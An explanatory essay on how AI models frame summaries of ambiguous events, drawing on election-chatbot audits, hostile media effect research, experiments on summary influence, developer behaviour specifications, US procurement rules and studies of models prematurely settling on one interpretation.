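In *Inside AI's election news diet*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days during the American midterm elections. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the searches and sources behind them. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls.

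The models also relied on different sources. Most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources when answering the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. A similar preference in the email case could lead one chatbot to the department's press release and another to a newspaper that had interviewed the colleague. These figures describe what the models searched for and cited, so they show that a frame could have entered an answer through its sources, but not how often one did.

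NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions involving 12 partisan websites that pose as local news. It published the audit through POLITICO in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and in 7.7 percent of answers a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Only one answer identified a site as partisan, so a reader would usually have had no warning that a campaign's allies might have written the source material.

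The 48.2 percent figure probably overstates how often chatbots cite such sites in ordinary election answers, because the questions involved those particular sites. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the differences between their rates, which ranged from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT, are also imprecise. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots. The audit counted citations and didn't measure whether the answers adopted the sites' framing.

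Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. This needn't reflect a preference in the models, because the left-leaning networks published much more during the period. The search tool can also make a difference. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up such sites in its responses about House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

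Ordinary search engines have similar problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search results. It also found that chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly about the same rate as search engines linked to them. But a list of links lets readers compare several headlines, while a chatbot may combine the pages into one account.

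*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) suggests that access to sources can produce what looks like a political preference. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models for advice on voting in Japan's 2026 election on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. When the voters had left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held similar positions. When the prompt gave no policy views, three of the five often recommended the Liberal Democratic Party, so the models weren't simply left-wing.

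Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports that the researchers traced the pattern to the models' citations. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while Japan's major news outlets have put up technical barriers to AI tools. Citations can't prove that the newspaper caused the recommendations, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to summaries too. If the newspapers that interviewed the colleague block AI tools and the official's department posts its statement freely, a chatbot may summarise the affair charitably because it never found the colleague's account.

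## Do readers notice the frame, and does it change their judgement?

Framed summaries can change readers' opinions, but the changes were modest in the larger experiments with model summaries. Readers' reports of slant are harder to interpret because people on opposite sides of a dispute often see opposite slants in the same text. None of these experiments measured how a model's summary affects the blame readers assign for an ambiguous event.

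### One event, two sets of witnesses

People can disagree about an event even when they watch it themselves. In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg, and each college's newspaper accused the other side. *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954) surveyed 324 students at the two colleges a week later. The game was called "rough and dirty" by 93 percent of the Princeton students and 42 percent of the Dartmouth students. Another 39 percent at Dartmouth wrote in "rough and fair", which wasn't an option on the form. Among Princeton students, 86 percent thought Dartmouth had started the rough play, while 53 percent of Dartmouth students thought both teams had.

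Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 97 students, who marked every infraction they saw. These are the average counts:

| Viewers | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups disagreed about Dartmouth's team but almost agreed about Princeton's. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film couldn't find the infractions he had heard about, and sent a telegram asking for the part he thought was missing.

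Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe, which goes further than their data. The players committed some number of infractions, and neutral referees could have counted them from the film. Without such a count, we can't tell whether Princeton students imagined fouls or Dartmouth students overlooked them. The groups had also been reading different campus newspapers, so loyalty may not be the only cause of their disagreement.

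In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) avoided that problem by assigning the key fact at random. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police for breaking up their demonstration. Everyone watched the same video, but half believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside an abortion clinic, and half believed they were opposing "don't ask, don't tell" outside a military recruitment office. That policy required gay members of the American armed forces to hide their sexuality.

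Participants with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened people, even when they believed they were watching the same protest. People with similar outlooks also disagreed if they had been told the protesters had different causes. Changing the stated cause was in effect an actor swap for human viewers, and it changed what they thought had physically happened as well as whom they sided with.

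This means that even a scrupulously open summary of the deleted emails would leave the official's supporters and opponents with different accounts of what happened, so their disagreement wouldn't show that the summary was slanted.

### When both sides complain

The hostile media effect is the tendency of people on each side of a dispute to see the same coverage as biased against them. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) demonstrated it with television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Lebanese militiamen had carried out the killings, and much of the coverage concerned Israel's responsibility. The participants were 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They watched 36 minutes of the coverage.

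| Average response | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues offer two explanations, and both probably contribute. People who believe that the facts overwhelmingly favour their side will consider an even-handed report unfair, because it gives the other side more credit than they think it deserves. People on opposite sides may also notice or remember different content. The second explanation would account for why their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references differed even though everyone had watched the same tape.

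The effect depends on how much people care. In follow-up work after the 1980 American presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency for Carter and Reagan supporters to see articles as hostile, apparently because few of them still had strong feelings about the race. Among the partisans who watched the Beirut coverage, those who considered themselves better informed saw more bias, so choosing knowledgeable raters doesn't solve the problem.

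A reader's complaint reflects both the reader and the text, so a panel's average rating depends on who is on the panel. The average across all 144 students was about 3.9, which suggests a lean against Israel, but the sample had far more pro-Israeli students than pro-Arab ones. Weighting those two groups equally and leaving out the neutral students raises the average to 4.8, which is nearly "fair".

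Coverage can be unbalanced even if both sides complain about it. The neutral students' rating of 3.8 suggests that this coverage may have leaned somewhat against Israel, although people who call themselves neutral can be biased too. Similarly, a summary of the email affair could be clearly unfair to the official and still annoy her opponents, who wanted it to be harsher.

A panel should therefore include people from both sides, and the tester should report their ratings separately. Comparing two summaries within each group also helps. Suppose the official's supporters rate the charitable email summary 5 on the same scale and the uncharitable one 2.5, while her opponents give them 7.5 and 5. The groups disagree about which summary is fair, but both rate the charitable one 2.5 points kinder to her, and that difference comes from the text.

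### Slant that both parties can see

Opposing sides sometimes agree on the direction of a slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which more than 10,000 people in the United States rated the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. The developers' own bias tests mostly use models, rather than people, as graders.

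On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans rated the slant as stronger. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's.

Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant, which makes these ratings more convincing than complaints from one party would be. If the hostile media effect had dominated, Democrats would have described the answers as leaning right. The effect may still explain why Republicans perceived a bigger slant. People rated answers to questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty, so the results don't show how they would rate summaries, and the models are now well over a year old.

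When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people rated the answers less biased and higher in quality, and were more likely to trust them. On the death penalty, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states were divided. An answer from an Alibaba model had argued only for abolition, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

The neutral answers also used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", so readers may have rewarded the tone as well as the coverage. A test of email summaries should separate the two, because a phrase like "the circumstances are complex" could make a summary sound fair even if it leaves out the colleague's account. The test would need one version that includes both accounts in plain language and another that sounds cautious but omits the colleague's.

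Hall acknowledges that an incorrect answer can seem neutral and a correct one biased. He also suggests that readers might interpret a plainly factual tone as slanted. That would be a problem for the version of the email story with the monthly deletion log, where an accurate summary would say that software deleted the folder. The official's opponents might well call that summary a whitewash.

### From noticing a frame to being moved by it

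Noticing a frame is different from being influenced by it. A reader might recognise "wiped" as a loaded word and still come away suspecting the official, while another might miss it but keep the same opinion because they had followed the affair for weeks. The studies of television coverage and political answers asked people what slant they saw. To test whether a frame changes opinions, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions and compare their opinions afterwards.

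Alessa and colleagues report the largest effect, from an experiment on shopping. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

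The paper's abstract describes this result as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap was about 32 percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 60 percent more likely.

Neither figure applies to summaries in general. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 4 percent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Between 6 and 21 percent turned a positive review neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. Roughly a quarter of all the summaries in the study changed the tone of their source, but few did so in the way the purchase experiment tested. An ordinary set of summaries might even reduce sales slightly.

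Framing may not explain the whole gap either, because a summary is also shorter and tidier than a customer review, and the reported comparison has no group that read a summary with the original tone intact. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78, which at these purchase rates implies roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. Decisions by the same shopper aren't independent, so this value overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance even if each person had made only one decision.

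Summaries of product reviews resemble summaries of contested events in that readers often rely on them without checking the source, but the differences matter more. A summary that turns a reviewer's negative opinion into a positive one is wrong, whereas a charitable summary of the deleted emails can be accurate. Few people feel loyal to a brand of radio, so they have little reason to resist a flattering description of one. Choosing a product is also a different kind of judgement from blaming someone.

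### Summaries in search results and history

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and better controlled experiment for *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had a summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and the control pages had no summary.

Readers of the benefit summaries had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than the control group's, and readers of the harm summaries had attitudes 0.27 standard deviations less favourable. The two groups were therefore about half a standard deviation apart. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen reader of a benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of a harm summary about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries made no difference.

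The summaries changed readers' attitudes more than their plans. The harm summaries reduced people's intention to act and their support for related policies by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, while the benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. However, the difference between the two kinds of summary could have been due to chance. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle slightly increased its effect on attitudes.

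Some of this influence may have been reasonable. A reader who learns about a health risk has reason to become more cautious, and a summary of harms gives different information from a summary of benefits. The email summaries also differ in information, because the charitable version omits the colleague's remark, which is relevant evidence. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to keep both accounts in every version and change only "deleted" to "cleared out" or "wiped".

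An experiment with summaries of historical events is closer to the email case. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 over the representation of ethnic minorities. Some participants read Wikipedia's entries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had been given either a neutral request or instructions to take a liberal or conservative slant. All the model's summaries were factually accurate.

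Participants then gave their views on strikes and on using school curricula to promote social justice, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's default summaries. The shift is very small, but it is direct evidence that a model's default summary of an event can influence readers even when it contains no errors.

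Shu and colleagues attribute the shift to a latent bias in GPT-4o, but Wikipedia's editors choose what to emphasise too. The questions were also about strikes and curricula in general, so a reader could come to approve of strikes without changing their view of who was to blame in Seattle.

Summaries with a liberal slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives in a liberal direction, whereas those with a conservative slant mainly affected people who were already conservative. An average over all readers would hide this difference, which is another reason to report results for each side.

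Readers' prior knowledge also seems to matter. Shu and colleagues deliberately chose obscure events, and Karell expected that summaries of something like the September 11 attacks would have no effect. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. Their benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, but their harm summaries didn't show the same pattern for attitudes. If familiarity does reduce a summary's influence, that influence is greatest for a new story about an official nobody has heard of, when the facts are also most likely to be ambiguous.

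In a direct test, researchers would give readers the charitable, uncharitable or open email summary at random, and give a control group the source text. They would ask how likely it is that the official was hiding evidence and how much blame she deserves. They would wait until afterwards to ask whether the summary seemed slanted, because that question could make readers wary. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether people who notice a frame are any less affected by it.

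In a study now under way, researchers at the UCLA Initiative to Study Hate plan to measure how model summaries change the political lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and to survey readers about how those changes affect their perception of antisemitism and Islamophobia. Their abstract gives no results yet. Vallone and colleagues found the two sides making opposite complaints on this subject, so the survey will be much easier to interpret if it reports each side's answers separately.

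## Should a model have a default frame, and which one?

A model that writes summaries will have some default frame, because it has to choose words and leave things out even when nobody asks for a particular reading. But some defaults are much less slanted than others. For an ambiguous event, the model should probably use plain wording, give each account the weight its evidence deserves, and require strong evidence before suggesting a bad motive. Developers' rules and US government policy roughly support this default, but they don't specify how much evidence an accusation needs.

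### Is every default equally slanted?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral about politics. Valuing neutrality means endorsing certain values, such as tolerance. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and declining to take a position helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because a decision's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Language models add technical obstacles, because their training data reflects people's biases and their output is partly random. A model that is neutral on average can therefore be biased in a particular response, so a charity score of zero doesn't mean that its summaries are open.

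The argument rules out perfect neutrality, but some summaries can still be less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". All three email summaries select and order the facts, but only the open one shows the reader both accounts and the lack of proof.

Some of their reasons also apply less well to an unresolved fact than to a political opinion. A moderate position between "routine" and "cover-up" would be something like "she was tidying up but also a little worried about the inquiry", which nobody has suggested. "No evidence so far settles her motive" is not a position of that kind. Testers can also compare two summaries without knowing the model's intentions or the consequences, for example with an actor swap.

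The objection that an open summary favours the stronger side is harder to answer. If the official keeps her job as long as nobody proves anything, an open summary helps her more than it helps her colleague. A model could compensate by favouring the weaker side, but it would then have to decide which side that is in every story, and it would sometimes cast suspicion on innocent people because of the office they hold. That seems worse than accepting that an open summary can have unequal effects.

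Refusing to summarise doesn't avoid the problem. Fisher and colleagues include refusal among their eight ways to approximate neutrality, but warn that a model becomes biased overall if it refuses requests from only one side. The browsers that declined to summarise Breitbart show how this could happen.

### Keep the source's frame

The simplest default is to pass on the source's frame. Someone who asks for a summary of an angry editorial presumably wants to know that it is angry. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, give the example of an article that quoted campaign groups' harsh criticism of an American climate plan. A summary saying the groups "criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would leave out how harsh they were and that the journalist chose to quote them.

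The study tested five ways of asking Llama-3-70B to summarise 60 news articles in up to 200 words. One was a plain request, and another asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three also told it to keep as many morally charged words as possible, using a list made by the model itself, by human annotators or by a classifier trained on the annotators' work. Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in each article and rated from 1 to 5 how well the summaries preserved them. Eight media experts rated the summaries of 24 articles and explained the differences they saw. The last column shows the share of the experts' comments on each method that concerned moral framing absent from the article.

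| Request | Charged words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Comments about added framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| "Preserve the framing" | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| Model's own list | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Annotators' list | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |

The plain summaries preserved the least framing, and 58 percent of the experts' comments on them were about its loss. Using the classifier's list worked best, although crowd workers rated the resulting summaries only 0.25 points higher than the plain ones. Simply asking the model to preserve the framing sometimes led it to add moral language to neutral passages. In the email case, a model might write "wiped" when the article had only said "deleted". The study measured moral framing rather than charity, but a word like "wiped" affects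 both.

Crowd ratings didn't correlate with the number of charged words a summary kept, which is another reason not to measure framing by counting loaded verbs.

The main objection to this default is that the source's frame may not be worth preserving. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that preserving it could reinforce stereotypes and amplify an article's biases. If a partisan website accuses the official of a cover-up, a frame-preserving summary repeats the accusation in an assistant's calm tone. And when a chatbot has found the article itself, the user did not choose its frame.

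Attribution solves much of this problem. "An opposition newspaper accuses an official of wiping emails to thwart an inquiry" reports the newspaper's frame without adopting it. Quotations can do the same, but plain summaries contained an average of 1.2, compared with 4.3 in the articles and 4.0 in summaries written after the model listed the charged words. The attributed sentence is a good summary of the article but a poor answer to someone who asks what happened to the emails, because it leaves out the official's explanation.

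### Use neutral wording

A model could instead default to the verb that implies the least, such as "deleted" rather than "wiped". A tester can easily check this by seeing whether the model uses the same verb for officials of both parties.

A summary that avoids loaded words can still slant the story by leaving things out. Bland wording can also hide what the evidence establishes. If investigators found that the official had used special software to make the emails unrecoverable, "wiped" would be the accurate verb and "deleted" would understate what she did.

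### Read the actor charitably

The best argument for a charitable frame is that it is fair to the official, who isn't there to respond. A reporter would normally call her for comment before printing an accusation, but a model summarising an article can't. She could lose her job or her reputation over a false accusation, and a later correction may never reach the people who read the first summary. The model also can't investigate, so it would have no new evidence for any suspicion it added.

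However, the people who suffer from wrongdoing are usually absent too. The folder might have contained somebody's complaint about mistreatment, and a summary that describes the deletion as routine would then protect the official and wrong the person who complained. If she mistreats other people later, they will have had no warning. Charity toward her can also be unfair to her colleague, because accepting "routine" as the whole truth suggests that the colleague was mistaken or malicious. And since models already rate hostile motives lower than people do, an instruction to be charitable could make that lean worse.

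Charitable summaries can also hide a pattern. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the official destroys evidence, and she deletes a folder shortly before an inquiry on four occasions. If each such deletion is three times as likely from someone who destroys evidence as from someone who doesn't, and the occasions are otherwise independent, the probability that she destroys evidence rises to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 percent. A model that summarised each deletion charitably, without mentioning the earlier ones, would give readers no reason to suspect her.

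### Follow the weight of the evidence

This default gives each account the prominence its evidence deserves. It adapts best to new facts. If a log shows that software empties the folder every month, the summary can report this plainly without giving the suspicion equal space. This avoids what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", treating a less credible view as equally valid.

Models can overdo balance. Fisher and colleagues asked four models questions about universal human rights and wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its responses. The test didn't cover summaries, and the models are now old, but a summary that gave a refuted rumour as much space as the log would have the same fault.

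The objection is that the model has to judge evidence it can't check. It may have only one article, written by someone who chose which witnesses to interview. Assumptions about the official's party or department may also affect its judgement. To limit this, the model can weigh only the evidence in the source and cite that evidence in the summary, so readers can see why one account gets more space.

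The only evidence in the emails is the official's word and her colleague's, and neither is proof. A summary that follows the evidence would therefore be very close to the open one.

The four defaults conflict less than they seem to. A model can describe the act in neutral words, use the evidence to decide how much space to give each account, and attribute a strong frame to the source it came from. Charity is more useful as a limit on accusations than as a way of describing everyone, which raises the question of where to set it.

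### How sure should a model be before it accuses someone?

A simple decision rule can illustrate this. Let *p* be the probability that the official was hiding evidence, *F* the cost of accusing her falsely, and *M* the cost of failing to accuse her if she did it. Accusing her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Accusing her is the better choice only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if

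*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed wrong, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10 / 11, or about 0.91.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *F* is 4 and *M* is 1. Accusing the official has an expected harm of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, while holding back has an expected harm of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so under the rule the summary should not accuse her. Calling her innocent would need separate justification, since it might clear someone who destroyed evidence. If wrongly clearing her is four times as bad as failing to clear her when she is innocent, the model should assign at least an 80 percent probability to her innocence before asserting it. At *p* = 0.3 that probability is only 70 percent, so the summary should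 leave the question open. Given these relative harms, it should do so whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The same threshold applies to hints. Suppose placing "wiped" next to the inquiry convinces half as many readers of the official's guilt as an outright accusation would. The hint then does half the harm if she is innocent and half the good if she is guilty. Halving both leaves the threshold at 0.8. A model that avoids outright accusations but hints at guilt without meeting that threshold would be breaking the rule.

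The rule also helps with the two departments whose histories made a cover-up 25 percent likely for one official and 67 percent likely for the other. With a threshold of 0.5, a model could accuse the second official but not the first, even though the articles about them are identical. A threshold of 0.8 prevents this by ruling out both accusations.

The rule is weakest when missing a wrong would do great harm. If a nurse may be poisoning patients, *M* might be four times *F*, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. The rule would then allow a summary to call her a poisoner when she is probably innocent. The summary should instead report the suspicion as a suspicion, for example by saying that police are investigating her, which warns patients without asserting anything false. The threshold should therefore be a requirement in addition to accuracy. Even at *p* = 0.85, a summary should say that the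 evidence points to a cover-up rather than state one as fact.

The numbers are also hard to obtain, because a model can't estimate *p* well from one short article and people disagree about the costs. But a developer who chooses a default is already judging these costs, and writing the judgement down would let others criticise it.

### One default for very many readers

A columnist who always gives officials the benefit of the doubt has a limited effect, because her regular readers know her habits and other columnists lean the other way. A popular model leans the same way for all its users, many of whom don't know it leans at all. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, makes a similar point about mistakes in general. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies tend to make the same choices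 and consistent errors add up.

A larger readership can also change the threshold for an accusation, but only if the harm from making a false accusation and the harm from omitting a true one grow at different rates. They probably do in the email case. Every additional reader who believes a false accusation harms the official further, whereas a true accusation may achieve most of its purpose once a few investigators have seen it. A widely used model should therefore be more cautious than a columnist about such an accusation. The difference would be smaller for a warning about a fraudulent builder, because every potential customer who reads it benefits.

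Fisher and colleagues suggest that systems with different biases could balance one another, much as newspapers do. They concede that this variety didn't yet exist in 2025, when most models leaned liberal, and that users would need to know each system's bias. People would also have to ask more than one model about the same event, which few are likely to do for a short news summary.

Another of their proposals, "reflective neutrality", has the model mirror each user's bias. This would avoid pushing everyone in the same direction, but the official's supporters would read that she cleared out a folder, while her opponents would read that she wiped it. Fisher and colleagues warn that this could reinforce people's biases. It also wouldn't help someone who wanted to find out what happened.

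### What developers ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user could ask for a speech accusing the official and get one. But a request to "summarise this scandal" uses a loaded word without telling the model to take sides, so the summary should stay objective. "Summarise how she covered it up" goes further by assuming a cover-up that nobody has established. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

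OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, its own standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But the Model Spec is partly a target, because OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI also says that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

Anthropic's constitution addresses framing more directly, telling Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Both of the leaning email summaries mislead in this way. But the rule concerns intentional deception, and a default frame may be unintended. The constitution also asks for neutral terms instead of loaded ones and for balanced information on contested questions, while warning against false balance when the evidence is clear. These instructions favour an open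 summary of the emails, and a plain statement that software deleted the folder if the log shows that it did.

Both companies want their models to be charitable to the *user*. The Model Spec's section "Assume best intentions" includes an example about helping someone write a business plan for a tobacco company. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence when it decides whether to help. Neither document seems to have a similar rule for people the model writes about, such as the official. If the official pasted in the article herself, the model could easily describe what she did with the charity it owes her as a user.

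### What the US government asks for

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

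The email story is incomplete and contradictory, so the first principle favours the open summary. The second principle matters mainly if the official's party changes the result. A model that excused every official equally would satisfy the second principle but break the first by presenting an uncertain claim as settled.

The order also illustrates Fisher and colleagues' argument that neutrality depends on prior values. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" an ideological dogma that models must not favour, and supporters of those policies would dispute that description.

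*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. They must request four basic things from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can also ask what standing instructions the model has for responding when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation", which describes an ambiguous event well. Other optional requests include results from tests that use pairs of political prompts, or scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. Because these requests are optional, an agency could buy a summarising tool without learning how it handles a story like the one about the emails.

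According to one footnote in Vought's guidance, truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. That is sensible, since such a summary might blame an employee for a breach without touching on party politics. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

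Agencies have since turned the policy into contract language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory in an October 2026 memo and supplied templates for staff to adapt to the risk of each purchase. By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, wrote a new clause that mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports these changes and notes that the clause keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

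Under the GSA clause, contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and "must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete or contradictory. This could mean that reasonable efforts are enough for both duties, or that the second duty is stricter. According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers document and productivity tools built on language models, which would include many that write summaries. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change.

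The clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "other factors". An agency could use this power to run an actor swap on invented events and count how often a tool's summaries leave the motive open. It would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before a summary may suggest guilt, because neither the order nor the guidance that followed sets a standard.

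## Should a summary present several readings?

A summary should present several readings when the evidence leaves more than one open and the difference matters to the reader. Language models don't do this reliably, though the evidence comes from tests of personal advice, opinion questions and disputed facts, not from summaries of ambiguous events.

### How often do models leave the matter open?

Interpretive closure means settling on one account of an ambiguous situation when the evidence doesn't establish it. *What Did They Mean?* measured this by giving GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 prompts about dating, teachers, work and friendship. In one, a woman laughs at everything the narrator says all evening but leaves without mentioning another meeting, and the narrator asks what that means. By the researchers' count, only 9 of the 72 responses left the ambiguity unresolved.

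To count as open, a response had to acknowledge the uncertainty, avoid settling on one interpretation and give no advice that depended on one. The researchers also coded three kinds of closure, and a response could show more than one:

- *Narrative closure* (29 responses) settles on a single account, either by building on the user's own theory or by replacing it with an equally confident alternative. From the laughter, Gemini concluded there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".
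- *Normative advice under uncertainty* (63 responses) recommends a step that presupposes one reading. When a friend hadn't repaid a debt, Gemini recommended a gentle conversation, which treats the debt as an awkward oversight.
- *False epistemic signaling* (63 responses) uses words like "maybe" but still organises the response around one favoured account.

False signaling is the most relevant to summaries because it is easy to mistake for openness. The sentence "The official may well have been tidying up, though it's possible she had heard about the inquiry" is hedged and mentions both accounts, but it clearly favours the official. A grader who looked for words like "may" would label it open.

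The published counts are inconsistent. An open response shouldn't show any kind of closure, but all 24 of Gemini's responses and 23 of GPT-4o's gave advice that presupposed a reading, and 22 of Claude's 24 used hedging that favoured one account. At most three responses can therefore have avoided all three kinds of closure, but the headline figure is nine. Nine is also the number of responses without advice that presupposed a reading, so the headline figure may be based on that code alone.

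Telling the story in the third person didn't make the models noticeably more open to several readings. They built on the narrator's theory less often, but they replaced it with a different one more often (in 6 of 36 responses, compared with 3 of 36 in the first person). They gave advice that presupposed one reading in 31 third-person responses and 32 first-person ones. The switch to the third person may have affected which reading a model settled on more than whether it settled on one.

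The study gives a poor estimate of how often a summary would close a question. The system prompt told the models that they were helping someone "interpret an ambiguous interpersonal situation", and the users wanted to know what somebody meant. Someone who requests a summary is asking for neither interpretation nor advice. The criterion was also strict, since a response could list four explanations and still fail because of a suggestion at the end. The first author coded the responses, and the paper reports no check of whether a second person would have agreed. The responses date from March 2025, so the models are old. The researchers call the work exploratory and don't claim to have measured how common closure is.

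In a newer and larger test, *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 604 invented social episodes in which someone's behaviour had several plausible explanations. The first prompt asked for a numbered list of plausible explanations, and only 4.8 percent of the certainty labels in the models' first responses were "high". This result looks more favourable, but it shows that models can give several readings on request, not that they do so by default.

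The next three prompts simulated a user who keeps returning to the same event. Two asked for shorter interpretations and the last asked for a clearer answer, but none added evidence. The models' answers became more certain. Some of that increase came from following the user's requests, but the answers were also more certain than when the models received the final request with no earlier conversation. Fong and colleagues suggest that models may treat repeated questions as a sign that the user is unhappy with uncertainty.

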